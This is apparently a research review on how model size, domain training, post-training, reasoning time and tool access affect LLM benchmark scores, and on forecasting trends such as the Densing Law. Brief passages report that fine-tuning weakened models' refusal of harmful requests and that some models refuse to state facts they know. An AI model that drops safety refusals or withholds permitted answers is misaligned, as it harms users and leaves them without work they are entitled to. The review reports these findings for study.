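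GPT-4's lead over the finance-trained model on ConvFinQA is weak evidence that size matters more than specialisation, though people often cite it for that, because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size and GPT-4 also had far more post-training. ConvFinQA supplies the figures a model needs, so it tests reading and calculation much more than stored financial knowledge. The comparison shows that training on hundreds of billions of tokens of financial text did not make up for weaker general ability on tasks that depend on reasoning.

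Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal and tax information, took a cheaper route in 2026 by building its model, Thomson, from an existing open model. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* identifies the existing model as Qwen 3.5 and describes Thomson as a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion total and 17 billion active parameters. Global Legal Post's *Thomson Reuters launches first proprietary LLM to take on legal AI startups* puts the cost of training at $40 million. When Thomson Reuters (2026) launched the model in August, it contrasted this approach with the billions of dollars that the leading AI companies typically spend.

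Hron and Schwarz (2026), the company's technology chief and its head of AI research, write in *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* that the model, Thomson, beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 across legal and general tests and could compete with Claude Opus 4.8. They attribute this to its knowledge of legal work. The detailed results in LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026) are more mixed. Thomson came first in three of seven comparisons with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which covered three legal tests and four general ones.

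Thomson's results by type of content look more like specialisation. On tax, legal and news content, it scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 for completeness and factual accuracy, but on open-web content it scored about 15 points lower than both models for accuracy. SiliconANGLE's *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters' legal assistant will use Thomson where it has an advantage and other companies' models elsewhere.

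Measuring how much Thomson Reuters's own data added requires comparing Thomson with the unmodified Qwen 3.5, not with rival models. Qwen 3.5 has the same number of parameters and was already a strong model. BloombergGPT did not start from a strong existing model, whereas Thomson Reuters can in principle repeat its training on a better open model when one appears.

### What specialisation costs

The clearest losses in general ability are in mathematics. The table shows accuracy on a German translation of the school mathematics test GSM8K. The Qwen figures come from the November study and the Mistral figures from the April one.

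| Model | Original | After medical text | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 31.6% | 24.7% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 71.2% | 57.9% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 78.8% | 72.0% | 76.2% |
| Mistral Small, 23.6 billion | 65.0% | 53.8% | 56.9% |

Training on medical text alone lowered these models' scores by 7 to 13 points. Merging recovered all of the loss in the two smaller models, most of it in the 8-billion-parameter model and only a little in Mistral Small. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model instead improved at mathematics in both studies. But its original version scored 58% in April and 48% in November on what should be the same test, so small differences in testing can affect scores as much as the training does.

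All eight merged models in the November study matched or beat their originals on average across five general tests, and Doll and colleagues report no catastrophic forgetting. But the five tests and the training text were all in German. The extra training in German could hide losses in other abilities, and the tests would not detect a decline in English or programming.

Malaquias Junior and colleagues tested their models' English knowledge with 4,688 MMLU questions. As the models got larger, those trained on specialised text retained more of that knowledge than those trained on general Portuguese text. The researchers attribute this to shorter training, because they tested each model at the point where it did best in its own field, and the large specialised models reached that point sooner. Stopping training early may therefore protect general ability more than the choice of documents does.

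The most detailed figures on truthfulness come from *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026), a study of three models with 1.1 to 2.6 billion parameters, trained on questions and answers from healthcare, law and finance. This was post-training of a small add-on, equal to less than half a percent of each model's parameters, so continued pretraining could affect truthfulness differently. The test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions written to elicit common falsehoods. The score is the share of probability a model assigns to true answers.

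| Model | Original | After healthcare | After law | After finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 37.4% | 36.7% | 37.0% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1.2 billion | 43.4% | 40.8% | 45.6% | 45.6% |
| Gemma 2, 2.6 billion | 53.1% | 46.2% | 52.3% | 47.5% |

Gemma 2 started with the highest score and lost the most, nearly 7 points after healthcare training. Llama 3.2 became slightly more truthful after law and finance training. The average change across all the combinations, including runs on deliberately misleading training data, was a loss of 1.7 points, but the effect varied considerably between models.

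The training also made models slightly less likely to refuse harmful requests. Gemma 2 failed to refuse 1.5% of 200 such requests before healthcare training and 11.8% afterwards. For Llama 3.2, the figure rose from 8.5% to 13.3%. An earlier version of the study reported 70% for Llama 3.2 after legal training, but the scoring program had missed refusals written with curly apostrophes. The corrected figure was 10%.

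## Post-training, reasoning and tools at a fixed size

Developers can also raise a model's exam score without training it on more documents from the field. They can train it to answer questions, let it reason for longer or give it web access. Comparing versions of one model shows the effect of these changes, because the number of parameters stays the same. Some of the gains are larger than a tenfold increase in size usually brings. The gains seem to come mostly from looking facts up or making better use of knowledge the model already had, and there is little sign that these changes add obscure facts to the parameters.

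### The same model before and after post-training

The linguistics and literature test by Foster and colleagues includes two model families in which the base model and its post-trained versions are the same size. The scores below are the human marks on the 222 questions the researchers used for these comparisons.

| Family | Parameters | Base model | Trained to follow instructions | Trained to reason |
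|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 | 14 billion | 2.5% | 34.9% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 671 billion | 2.7% | 40.5% | 49.1% |

Instruction training added 32 points to the smaller model's score and 38 to the larger one's. DeepSeek V3 has 48 times as many parameters as Ministral Instruct but scored less than 6 points higher.

These gains do not show that the base models knew almost nothing about language. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may follow a question with another question instead of answering it. The base models also had shorter output limits than their post-trained versions, and the prompt formats varied. Ministral's base model left 22 of the 236 answers blank, but blanks can't be the main reason for the low scores. In a second run with reworded questions, both base models answered everything and still scored less than 8% when marked automatically by GPT-5.6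 Sol.

A more likely reason is that the researchers gave the models no worked examples, the usual way to show a base model what kind of answer to write. DeepMind's Chinchilla, which also had no post-training, scored 67.6% on MMLU. Foster and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy, who found that models recognised grammatical distinctions more reliably than they answered explicit questions about them. A model can therefore have knowledge that it does not express when asked.

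Foster and colleagues conclude that post-training adds linguistic skills one at a time, because post-trained models did fairly well on logical inference but badly on ambiguity and literary style. Uneven pretraining text could produce the same pattern, and so could post-training that brings out some existing abilities better than others. The LittleLearner experiments support the last explanation, since post-training mostly brought out what a model had learned in pretraining.

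Reasoning training had mixed results. DeepSeek R1 scored 8.6 points above V3, but Ministral's reasoning version scored 5 points below its instruction-following one. In the run with reworded questions, 35.5% of the reasoning version's outputs contained no readable answer. When the researchers excluded those outputs, the reasoning version scored 29.8% and the instruction-following version 28.3% on the same 199 questions under Sol's grading, so reasoning made little difference.

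Post-training a model that already follows instructions changes scores much less. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than Kimi K3 on the Japanese finance exams. It gained 4 to 7 points on four of the six exams and nothing on the other two, including the tax accountant exam. Both models scored by far their lowest on the tax exam, about 48%, which consists of essays and long calculations. K3's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the 3.5-point gain is only approximate.

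### Reasoning for longer

Sugiura and colleagues also ran models at their lowest reasoning setting. Every model with an adjustable setting did better at its highest, but the gains varied.

| Model | Lowest setting | Highest setting | Tokens per question, lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.1% | 93.6% | 700 and 4,800 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.1% | 88.8% | 1,100 and 6,600 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 78.4% | 83.4% | 3,900 and 14,300 |
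| Kimi K3 | 72.5% | 79.9% | 1,800 and 16,600 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 71.7% | 73.1% | 9,000 and 23,500 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 50.8% | 57.7% | 3,300 and 26,400 |

Post-training and reasoning time can partly replace each other. At its lowest reasoning setting, K3.1 Pro came within 1.5 points of K3 at its highest, while generating about a quarter as much text.

If longer reasoning helps more with working things out than with remembering them, it should help most on calculation. On average, these six models gained 6.4 points on the two bookkeeping exams, where most answers are computed values, and 3.3 points on the other four. Without GLM 5.3 Flash, the averages are 4.6 and 3.4, so the pattern is weak. The models gained almost nothing on the exam for bank-counter staff, which mostly tests knowledge.

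### Whether reasoning finds facts or adds them

Li's test of obscure facts gives better evidence, because its questions require little reasoning. Li compared 30 models with and without their thinking mode, a setting that makes a model write out its reasoning before it answers. Thinking raised the score for 18 of the 30 models, by 2.3 points on average. The changes ranged from a loss of 11.0 points to a gain of 17.3. If thinking were equally likely to raise or lower a model's score, at least 18 of the 30 would improve about 18% of the time, so these results don't show that thinking usually helps.

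On Li's line of score against size, the average gain is equivalent to making a model 1.4 times larger. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the biggest gain, equivalent to growing about twelvefold, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell as if the model had shrunk to a fifth of its size. Neither model's parameters changed, so one setting could badly mislead anyone who estimates a model's undisclosed size from its score.

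However, the relationship between size and score hardly changes when thinking models are excluded. Li found a slope of 15.1 points per tenfold increase in size across 52 dense models, and 15.0 across the 42 that were not thinking models.

A model's parameters stay fixed while it answers, so reasoning can't store new facts, but it can make stored facts easier to recall. Asked when a museum opened, a model might first write the founder, the city and the building, each of which makes the right year more likely to come next. It might also list several possible years and reject those that don't fit. These steps would help close the gap that Calderon and colleagues found between the facts a model has stored and those it can recall without reasoning.

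Li reaches the same conclusion from results across seven tiers of obscurity. Thinking helped most in tiers 3 and 4 and not at all in tier 7, where hardly any model has the facts. Retrieval would produce this pattern, but scores in the middle tiers also have the most room to change for any reason. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results are stronger evidence. It answered 16.5% of tier 6 questions correctly without thinking and 46.4% with it. If the model was recalling these answers and not guessing them, its parameters held far more facts than its direct answers showed.

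OpenAI's "Pro" models, which use more computation on each question, provide another check. The Pro versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 scored only 0.8 to 1.2 points above the ordinary versions, but GPT-5.4 Pro scored 5.5 points above GPT-5.4.

OpenAI does not say whether the two models in each pair share the same parameters, so Li compares their mistakes. Models trained separately almost never invent the same wrong answer to an obscure question. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the hard questions that both got wrong, while the median for models from different developers was zero. For GPT-5.4 and its Pro version the figure was only 10%, so they may differ in much more than thinking time, which would help explain the larger gain. These comparisons are suggestive at best because they use few questions, 69 in the case of GPT-5.4.

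### How refusals lower scores

Most of the large losses from thinking came from refusals, which get no marks under Li's scoring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost its 11 points largely because it declined more questions when it reasoned first.

The effect can also go in the opposite direction. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 14.6 points from thinking, and Li describes it as a model that knows facts but refuses to state them. Some of that gain may come from answering more questions rather than from better recall. Telling how much would require the refusal rates with and without thinking, or a version of the test in which models must give a best guess.

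Refusals are a serious problem for estimating what a model has stored, but they matter much less for predicting how it will do on a professional exam. Sugiura and colleagues used a multiple-choice prompt that instructs the model to end with an option number, which leaves little room to decline. On the linguistics test, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters refused a question about how the phrase "in sexless marriages" attaches to the rest of a sentence, and a safety filter blocked 47 of Claude Fable 5's 2,131 answers to reworded questions. But when Foster and colleagues dropped every question that any model had left blank, no score moved by more than 1.3 points.

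### Japanese finance exams with the web and a terminal

If models lose marks mainly because they lack knowledge, a model that can look things up should recover many of those marks. Sugiura and colleagues tested this by giving all 12 models a web connection, a terminal for running calculations and up to six hours per question. For each model, they tried two or three harnesses (the software that connects a model to such tools) and reported the best result.

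The last column below, calculated from their scores, gives the gain as a share of the marks the model lost without tools.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Share of lost marks recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.8% | 96.4% | 0.6 | 14% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.6% | 97.3% | 3.7 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.8% | 94.2% | 5.4 | 48% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 92.9% | 9.5 | 57% |
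| Kimi K3 | 79.9% | 91.0% | 11.1 | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.1% | 91.5% | 18.4 | 68% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 62.5% | 85.9% | 23.4 | 62% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 62.1% | 86.3% | 24.2 | 64% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.1% | 74.7% | 15.6 | 38% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 58.2% | 75.1% | 16.9 | 40% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 57.7% | 87.6% | 29.9 | 71% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 50.9% | 75.8% | 24.9 | 51% |

Every model improved with tools, and the gap between the best open-weight model and the best proprietary one shrank from 12.4 points to 4.4, partly because the leaders had few marks left to gain. The best open-weight model lost four times as many marks as the best proprietary one without tools, and still 2.6 times as many with them.

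Sugiura and colleagues examined how four of the models used the tools. These models searched or read web pages in 56% to 66% of tasks but ran calculations in only 9% to 28%. They consulted the Japanese government's database of statutes most often. The answer to one accountancy question depended on a rule that Japan amended in March 2026. Claude Fable 5 is a very large model, but its training data ends in January, so extra parameters could not have supplied the amended rule. It failed the question in all three runs without tools. With tools, it found the current statute and answered correctly every time.

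Some of the gains probably don't come from looking up facts. Five of the open-weight models, including GLM 5.3 Flash, lost marks without tools because they ran out of tokens, and working in many short steps could have prevented that. Scores also depend on the harness. Kimi K2.6 scored 74.7% with the best of its three harnesses and 43.9% with its developer's own harness, 15 points below its score without tools.

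The ranking of the models changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (identical rankings would give 1). The researchers infer that stored knowledge still helps a model that has tools, because the model has to know what to look for and how to apply what it finds. That is plausible, but a model that reasons well would lead both rankings even if stored knowledge no longer mattered. Much of the agreement also comes from the three proprietary models, which kept the top three places. Among the nine open-weight models alone, the rank correlation was 0.70.

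Size mattered less once the models had tools. Kimi K3, which has roughly five times as many parameters as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, beat it by 7 points without tools, but the two were level with them. Kimi K2.6 and Mistral Large 4, which have about a trillion parameters each, came last and second to last. They recovered about 40% of their lost marks, compared with 68% for DeepSeek's smaller model. Using tools well seems to depend mainly on training.

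### A 30-billion model that beats a 120-billion one

A newer model separates the two kinds of ability more sharply. In late November, Sakana AI (2026), the Japanese company behind the finance test, announced Namazu Small. It built the model from the base version of Nemotron 3 Nano, an open model from the chipmaker Nvidia, by adding continued pretraining and its own post-training. It then compared Namazu Small with Nvidia's finished version of Nano and with Nemotron 3 Super. Namazu Small and Nano each have 30 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones. Super has four times as many of each, at 120 billion and 12 billion.

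As Hamza Faisal (2026) reports in *Sakana's 30B Namazu Small Beats Nvidia's 120B Nemotron Super on 25 Benchmarks*, Namazu Small averaged 60.1 across 25 tests, Super 56.2 and Nano 50.2. These are some of the individual scores that Sakana AI published:

| Test | Main demand on the model | Nano, 30 billion | Super, 120 billion | Namazu Small, 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Find hard-to-locate facts on the web | 29.3 | 36.1 | 73.5 |
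| DeepSearchQA | Research a question on the web | 70.7 | 65.4 | 84.3 |
| LLM-jp LongBench | Answer questions on long Japanese texts | 67.0 | 60.0 | 86.0 |
| LongBench-Cite | Answer from long texts and cite passages | 67.4 | 68.3 | 80.2 |
| LongBench v2 | Answer questions on long texts | 44.3 | 53.1 | 45.7 |
| HealthBench | Answer health questions | 47.5 | 53.7 | 40.6 |

On BrowseComp, quadrupling the size added 7 points, while different training at the same size added 44. But about two thirds of Namazu Small's lead over Super comes from just two tests, BrowseComp and LLM-jp LongBench. Namazu Small won five of the nine web-search tests, two of them by less than half a point. On HealthBench it scored lower than Nvidia's own version of the same-sized model.

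The result reverses when the model has to answer from memory. SimpleQA Verified is a set of 1,000 short factual questions based on OpenAI's SimpleQA. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) removed wrong answers and duplicates and corrected an imbalance of topics, to measure knowledge held in the parameters more reliably. According to Faisal, Namazu Small scored 6.8 on it and Super 18.1.

A gap of 11.3 points for a fourfold difference in size is equivalent to about 19 points for a tenfold difference. That is close to the 16 points that Li measured on other obscure facts, but a comparison of two models from different developers is weak evidence for how scores change with size. Sakana AI acknowledges that Namazu Small did not improve much on tests of internal knowledge. The scores do not show whether continued pretraining had little effect on these tests because the company aimed its training at search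 and document reading or because a model of this size had little room for more facts.

Namazu Small's overall average therefore depends heavily on which tests go into it. Nine of the 25 are web-search tests, and eight test how well a model uses supplied text or follows instructions. If all 25 had been like SimpleQA Verified, the larger model would easily have had the higher average.

The same question arises for any professional exam, and one way to answer it is to give models the relevant documents and see how much their scores rise. The Japanese finance exams depended heavily on facts that models could look up. Wind and colleagues gave their models no statutes for the German tax exam, so its scores reflect both memory of the law and skill in applying it. Tax advisers normally have the statutes to hand, and if the models had them too, the German ranking might change as much as GLM 5.3 Flash's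 did when it rose from eleventh place to seventh.

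## Change over time, and parameter count as a forecasting input

Training recipes improve every year, so the score a given number of parameters can reach changes too. Since 2023, the size a model needs for a given score has fallen very fast on tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding, but has hardly changed on tests of obscure facts, such as founding years. A forecast based on size therefore goes out of date quickly for a coding test but slowly for a test of obscure facts.

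### Capability density and the Densing Law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured this change in *Densing Law of LLMs* using capability density, which is the parameter count a reference model would need to match a model's score, divided by that model's actual parameter count. If a 4-billion-parameter model scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model would, its density is 3.

The reference is a fitted curve. The team trained models of six sizes, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter, and fitted a formula like DeepMind's but without the floor:

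loss = a/N^α + b/D^β

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The loss covers only the answers to test questions. GPT-4o wrote out reasoning steps for these answers, because most of the tests supply none. The small models mostly scored no better than random guessing, so the team used larger models, from 0.5 billion to tens of billions of parameters, to fit an S-shaped curve that turns loss into a test score. Any model's score can then be converted back into a loss, and that loss into a reference size, assuming that the reference model saw one trillion tokens.

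Xiao and colleagues applied this to 29 open base models and five tests: MMLU, a logic test, a mathematics test and two programming tests. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and MiniCPM-3 with 4 billion reached about 3. A line through the highest densities at each date implied a doubling every 95 days. The final version appeared on the cover of *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. It covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* from Tsinghua University.

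The direction of this trend is clear, but the rate is uncertain. A density of 3 for Gemma 2 means a reference size of 27 billion parameters, over thirty times larger than the biggest model the team trained to fit the loss formula. The trillion tokens are also about twenty times more text than any of those models were trained on. MiniCPM-3's density should be close to 1, because the reference models were trained on its training text, but it is not. A longer training run could explain the difference, and so could an error in extending the curve so far. The team also develops the MiniCPM models, one of which shares the record.

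Part of the growth in density comes from training on more text. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, while the reference model is always trained on one trillion. Longer training therefore raises measured density, as do cleaner data and better methods. Extra text helps a model of fixed size only up to a point, so this source of growth must eventually end.

### From 70 billion parameters to 7 billion

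A tenfold reduction in parameters takes log₂(10), or about 3.3, halvings. At 3.5 months per halving, that is 11.6 months, so a score that needs 70 billion parameters today would need 7 billion in about a year. Xiao and colleagues give an example over a shorter period, in which MiniCPM-1, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched or beat Mistral 7B about four months after Mistral 7B came out, with roughly a third of the parameters.

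The same arithmetic gives 0.6 billion parameters after two years and 56 million after three. At 2 bits per parameter, a 56-million-parameter model could store about 12 million facts that each take as many bits as a founding year. If the original score depended on recalling many more separate facts than that, no training recipe could reproduce it at that size.

Long extrapolations also depend heavily on the exact rate. On MMLU, Xiao and colleagues found that density doubled about every 144 days before the release of ChatGPT and every 95 days afterwards. Over three years, the required model size falls about 190-fold at the slower rate and almost 3,000-fold at the faster one. Li illustrates the law with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023, a much smaller reduction that amounts to a halving about every 11 months.

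Forecasters interested in what ordinary hardware will run have some evidence that doesn't depend on a reference curve. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracked the best open model that a MacBook Pro could run, using Artificial Analysis' index of general ability. The best score rose from 10 to 47 in 24 months. A compressed 14 GB Gemma 4 now scores 31, while the older GLM-4.5-Air, at 57 GB, scores 23. Hugging Face reports a doubling every 10.7 months, but that is the doubling time of the index score, so it isn't comparable with the 3.5 months for density.

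### The same question asked of obscure facts

Li tested whether the law extends to obscure facts by adding release date to the line of score against size:

score = slope × log₁₀(size) + gain × months + constant

If the law applied, the model size needed for a given score would halve every 3.5 months. A halving is 0.30 of a tenfold change on a log scale. With a slope of about 15 points per tenfold change, scores at a fixed size would therefore rise by 4.5 points every 3.5 months, or 1.29 points a month (0.0129 in Li's paper, which expresses scores as fractions). Across 100 open models, the measured gain was 0.0013 a month on the same fractional scale, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033.

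A model of fixed size would therefore gain 1.6 points a year on obscure facts, compared with the 15.5 that the Densing Law implies. A gain of 1.6 points is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as many parameters, and a gain of 15.5 points to having about 11 times as many. Li correctly describes the measured gain as indistinguishable from zero, but the top of the interval is 4 points a year. That would be equivalent to about 1.8 times as many parameters, which is a useful improvement but far less than the Densing Law implies.

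The LessWrong reanalysis by Sturb and LawrenceC used an earlier version with 96 models, in which the gain was slightly negative, at −0.0010 a month. They refitted the line with separate starting levels for each developer and then for each model family. They also dropped the thinking variants, left out the open landmark models and changed the scoring rule. The gain stayed within 0.004 a month of zero in every case. This is one of the few results in Li's paper that held up under their checks.

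But they objected to the word "falsified" because Xiao and colleagues never meant the law to cover recall of facts, and they read Li's result as showing that the law fails on this set of questions. They do call the Densing Law paper "very suspect", without giving reasons. Li's revised paper still lists "Densing Law falsification" among its contributions.

Refusals earn no marks. If newer open models decline more questions than older ones, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the flat trend understates how much knowledge they have stored.

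### How both findings can be true

Four of the five tests behind the Densing Law measure logic, mathematics or programming, skills that better training can fit into fewer parameters. Arbitrary facts, however, take a minimum number of bits to store. Only MMLU tests much knowledge, and most of that is textbook material that appears in many documents. A small model has room for that material and can learn it from more and cleaner text. Some of the gain on MMLU isn't knowledge, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues traced most of the newer models' lead at equal computation to practice with multiple-choice questions.

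A flat average over time is also compatible with large differences between recipes, such as the gap between Cohere's Command R+ and Command A. The data show no steady improvement across all developers. A likely reason is that developers have aimed most of their improvements at code, mathematics and reasoning, where customers and published rankings reward them.

Li's trend covers only open models, and the leading proprietary ones seem to behave differently. The highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' closed-book test of specialised facts rose by 40 points in about a year. Even in Li's steepest tier, accuracy rises by only about 30 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, so a gain of 40 points from size alone would require a model roughly 22 times larger. If Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters for Grok 4 is right, a model 22 times larger would have about 65 trillion, more than four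 times the top of Li's range for GPT-5.5. Longer reasoning, better data or training aimed at such questions probably explains much of the gain.

### OpenAI's record of prediction error

Leading developers normally publish neither parameter counts nor loss, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes loss, which he calls log-perplexity, as a measure that developers could use to compare models and agree safety standards.

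The test text is code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses per token of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model that began producing major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

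Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Test scores rose a great deal over that period, and a forecaster who looked only at pretraining would have missed nearly all of the increase.

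The steep part is much weaker evidence about size. Under the exponents Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020, a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 11 times the parameters, provided the data kept pace, or about 37 times the computation. This is only a rough guide, because those exponents come from web text and small models, but it suggests that scale alone could have produced the whole fall. Better data or training methods could have produced it too. Under the same exponents, multiplying size by a fixed factor every year would lower the loss by slightly less each time, so faster growth in scale or better methods would be needed to explain the acceleration.

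gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, argues that both arrived together. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition. On this account the break in the trend is a backlog clearing, followed by several increases in scale in quick succession, and the fast rate need not last. The timing fits, though the argument rests on public remarks and outside guesses about OpenAI's training runs.

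The choice of text is another limitation. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, because recent models train more heavily on code. OpenAI admits that the amount of test text is small. The company also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the graph may not correct for this.

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the loss of 19 open models on code, web text and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures agreed closely, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's curve reflects code alone, though open models may not behave like OpenAI's. Falling loss on code or general web pages is also weak evidence that a model has learned the exceptions in a tax statute.

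Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, from its base model's loss and its release date. Together, loss and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. His main result is that, at a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. This is about half of the 13.3 points a year that the best open models gained, and the other half came with lower loss.

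The index and OpenAI's loss have also diverged among the top models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note on why the loss broke its trend in 2026 while two capability indexes did not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's, makes the narrower claim that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

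### Estimating a size that nobody publishes

A forecaster who wants to use a leading model's parameter count must first estimate it. One method infers it from the price and speed of the service, using assumptions about hardware and profit margins. Li puts the method's error at twofold or more, because outsiders can't see which chips a company uses, how many requests it processes together or how far it has compressed the model.

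Price is an especially unstable guide to model size. Xiao and colleagues found that the price of a million tokens from a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024, a factor of 267. By their doubling time, the size needed for that quality would have fallen about 67-fold. The remaining factor of four came from elsewhere, such as more efficient software for running models, so attributing the whole price drop to smaller models would have overstated the reduction in size fourfold.

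Li's own method estimates size from recall of obscure facts, with a 90% range of about threefold in either direction, and wider for the largest models. The table shows how much an error in size changes a forecast on three of the tests, given their size slopes.

| Test | Size slope | Error in score if size is wrong twofold | Error in score if size is wrong threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts, all tiers | 15.9 | 4.8 points | 7.6 points |
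| German tax exam | 12.2 | 3.7 points | 5.8 points |
| Medical questions | 4.8 | 1.4 points | 2.3 points |

Errors in estimated size are tolerable on medical questions only because size matters so little there. On obscure facts, where size is most informative, a threefold error shifts the forecast by as much as the difference between a good training recipe and an average one. Estimating a model's size from its recall and then using that size to forecast recall is also circular. A forecaster who already has a model's score on one test of obscure facts should use it directly to predict the model's score on another.

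### Which input suits which test

Size is most useful for forecasting how open models score on closed-book questions about long-tail facts. Li's line predicts a score of about 48%, give or take 8 points, for an open 30-billion-parameter model, and the trend over time suggests that this forecast will still be roughly right for a model released next year. The relevant count is total parameters. Size also helps rank models within one developer's series, as it did for the Qwen2.5 models on the German tax exam.

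Forecasting scores on professional exams requires a model's release date as well as its size. Size predicted scores well in the German tax study partly because the general models were all about the same age. Based on the line fitted to those models, a new 30-billion-parameter model would score 19%, which is almost certainly too low by now. On the US medical licensing questions, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters scored 24 points higher than Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, which came out 20 months earlier. The models come from different developers, so date does not explain the whole gap, but scores on this test rise so slowly with size that no realistic increase in size would have added as much. On exams like these, size mainly explains differences between models of the same generation, and each new generation scores higher at a given size.

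Where developers disclose training computation, it predicts scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests better than parameter count does, because it also reflects the amount of training text. The Llama models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared illustrate this. The leading companies rarely publish either figure.

Release date predicts model performance on software tasks well, even without parameter count. METR (2026) tracks the length of task that models can complete, measured by how long people take, and found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the task-length estimate for any single model could be off by a factor of 2.3.

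Trends by date can still change slope when training methods change. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fitted lines to scores on four measures. On three of them, reasoning models needed a separate, steeper line. On the fourth, based on coding tasks with only five attempts and no tools, one line for all models fitted best. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks of that kind.

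Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) write in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on advanced tests has required more costly models. A trend fitted to the best scores by date therefore partly reflects growth in model size and reasoning time that a forecaster can't see. It will overstate progress for anyone limited to a fixed budget or a single graphics card. A trend fitted only to open models below the relevant size is a better starting point for them.
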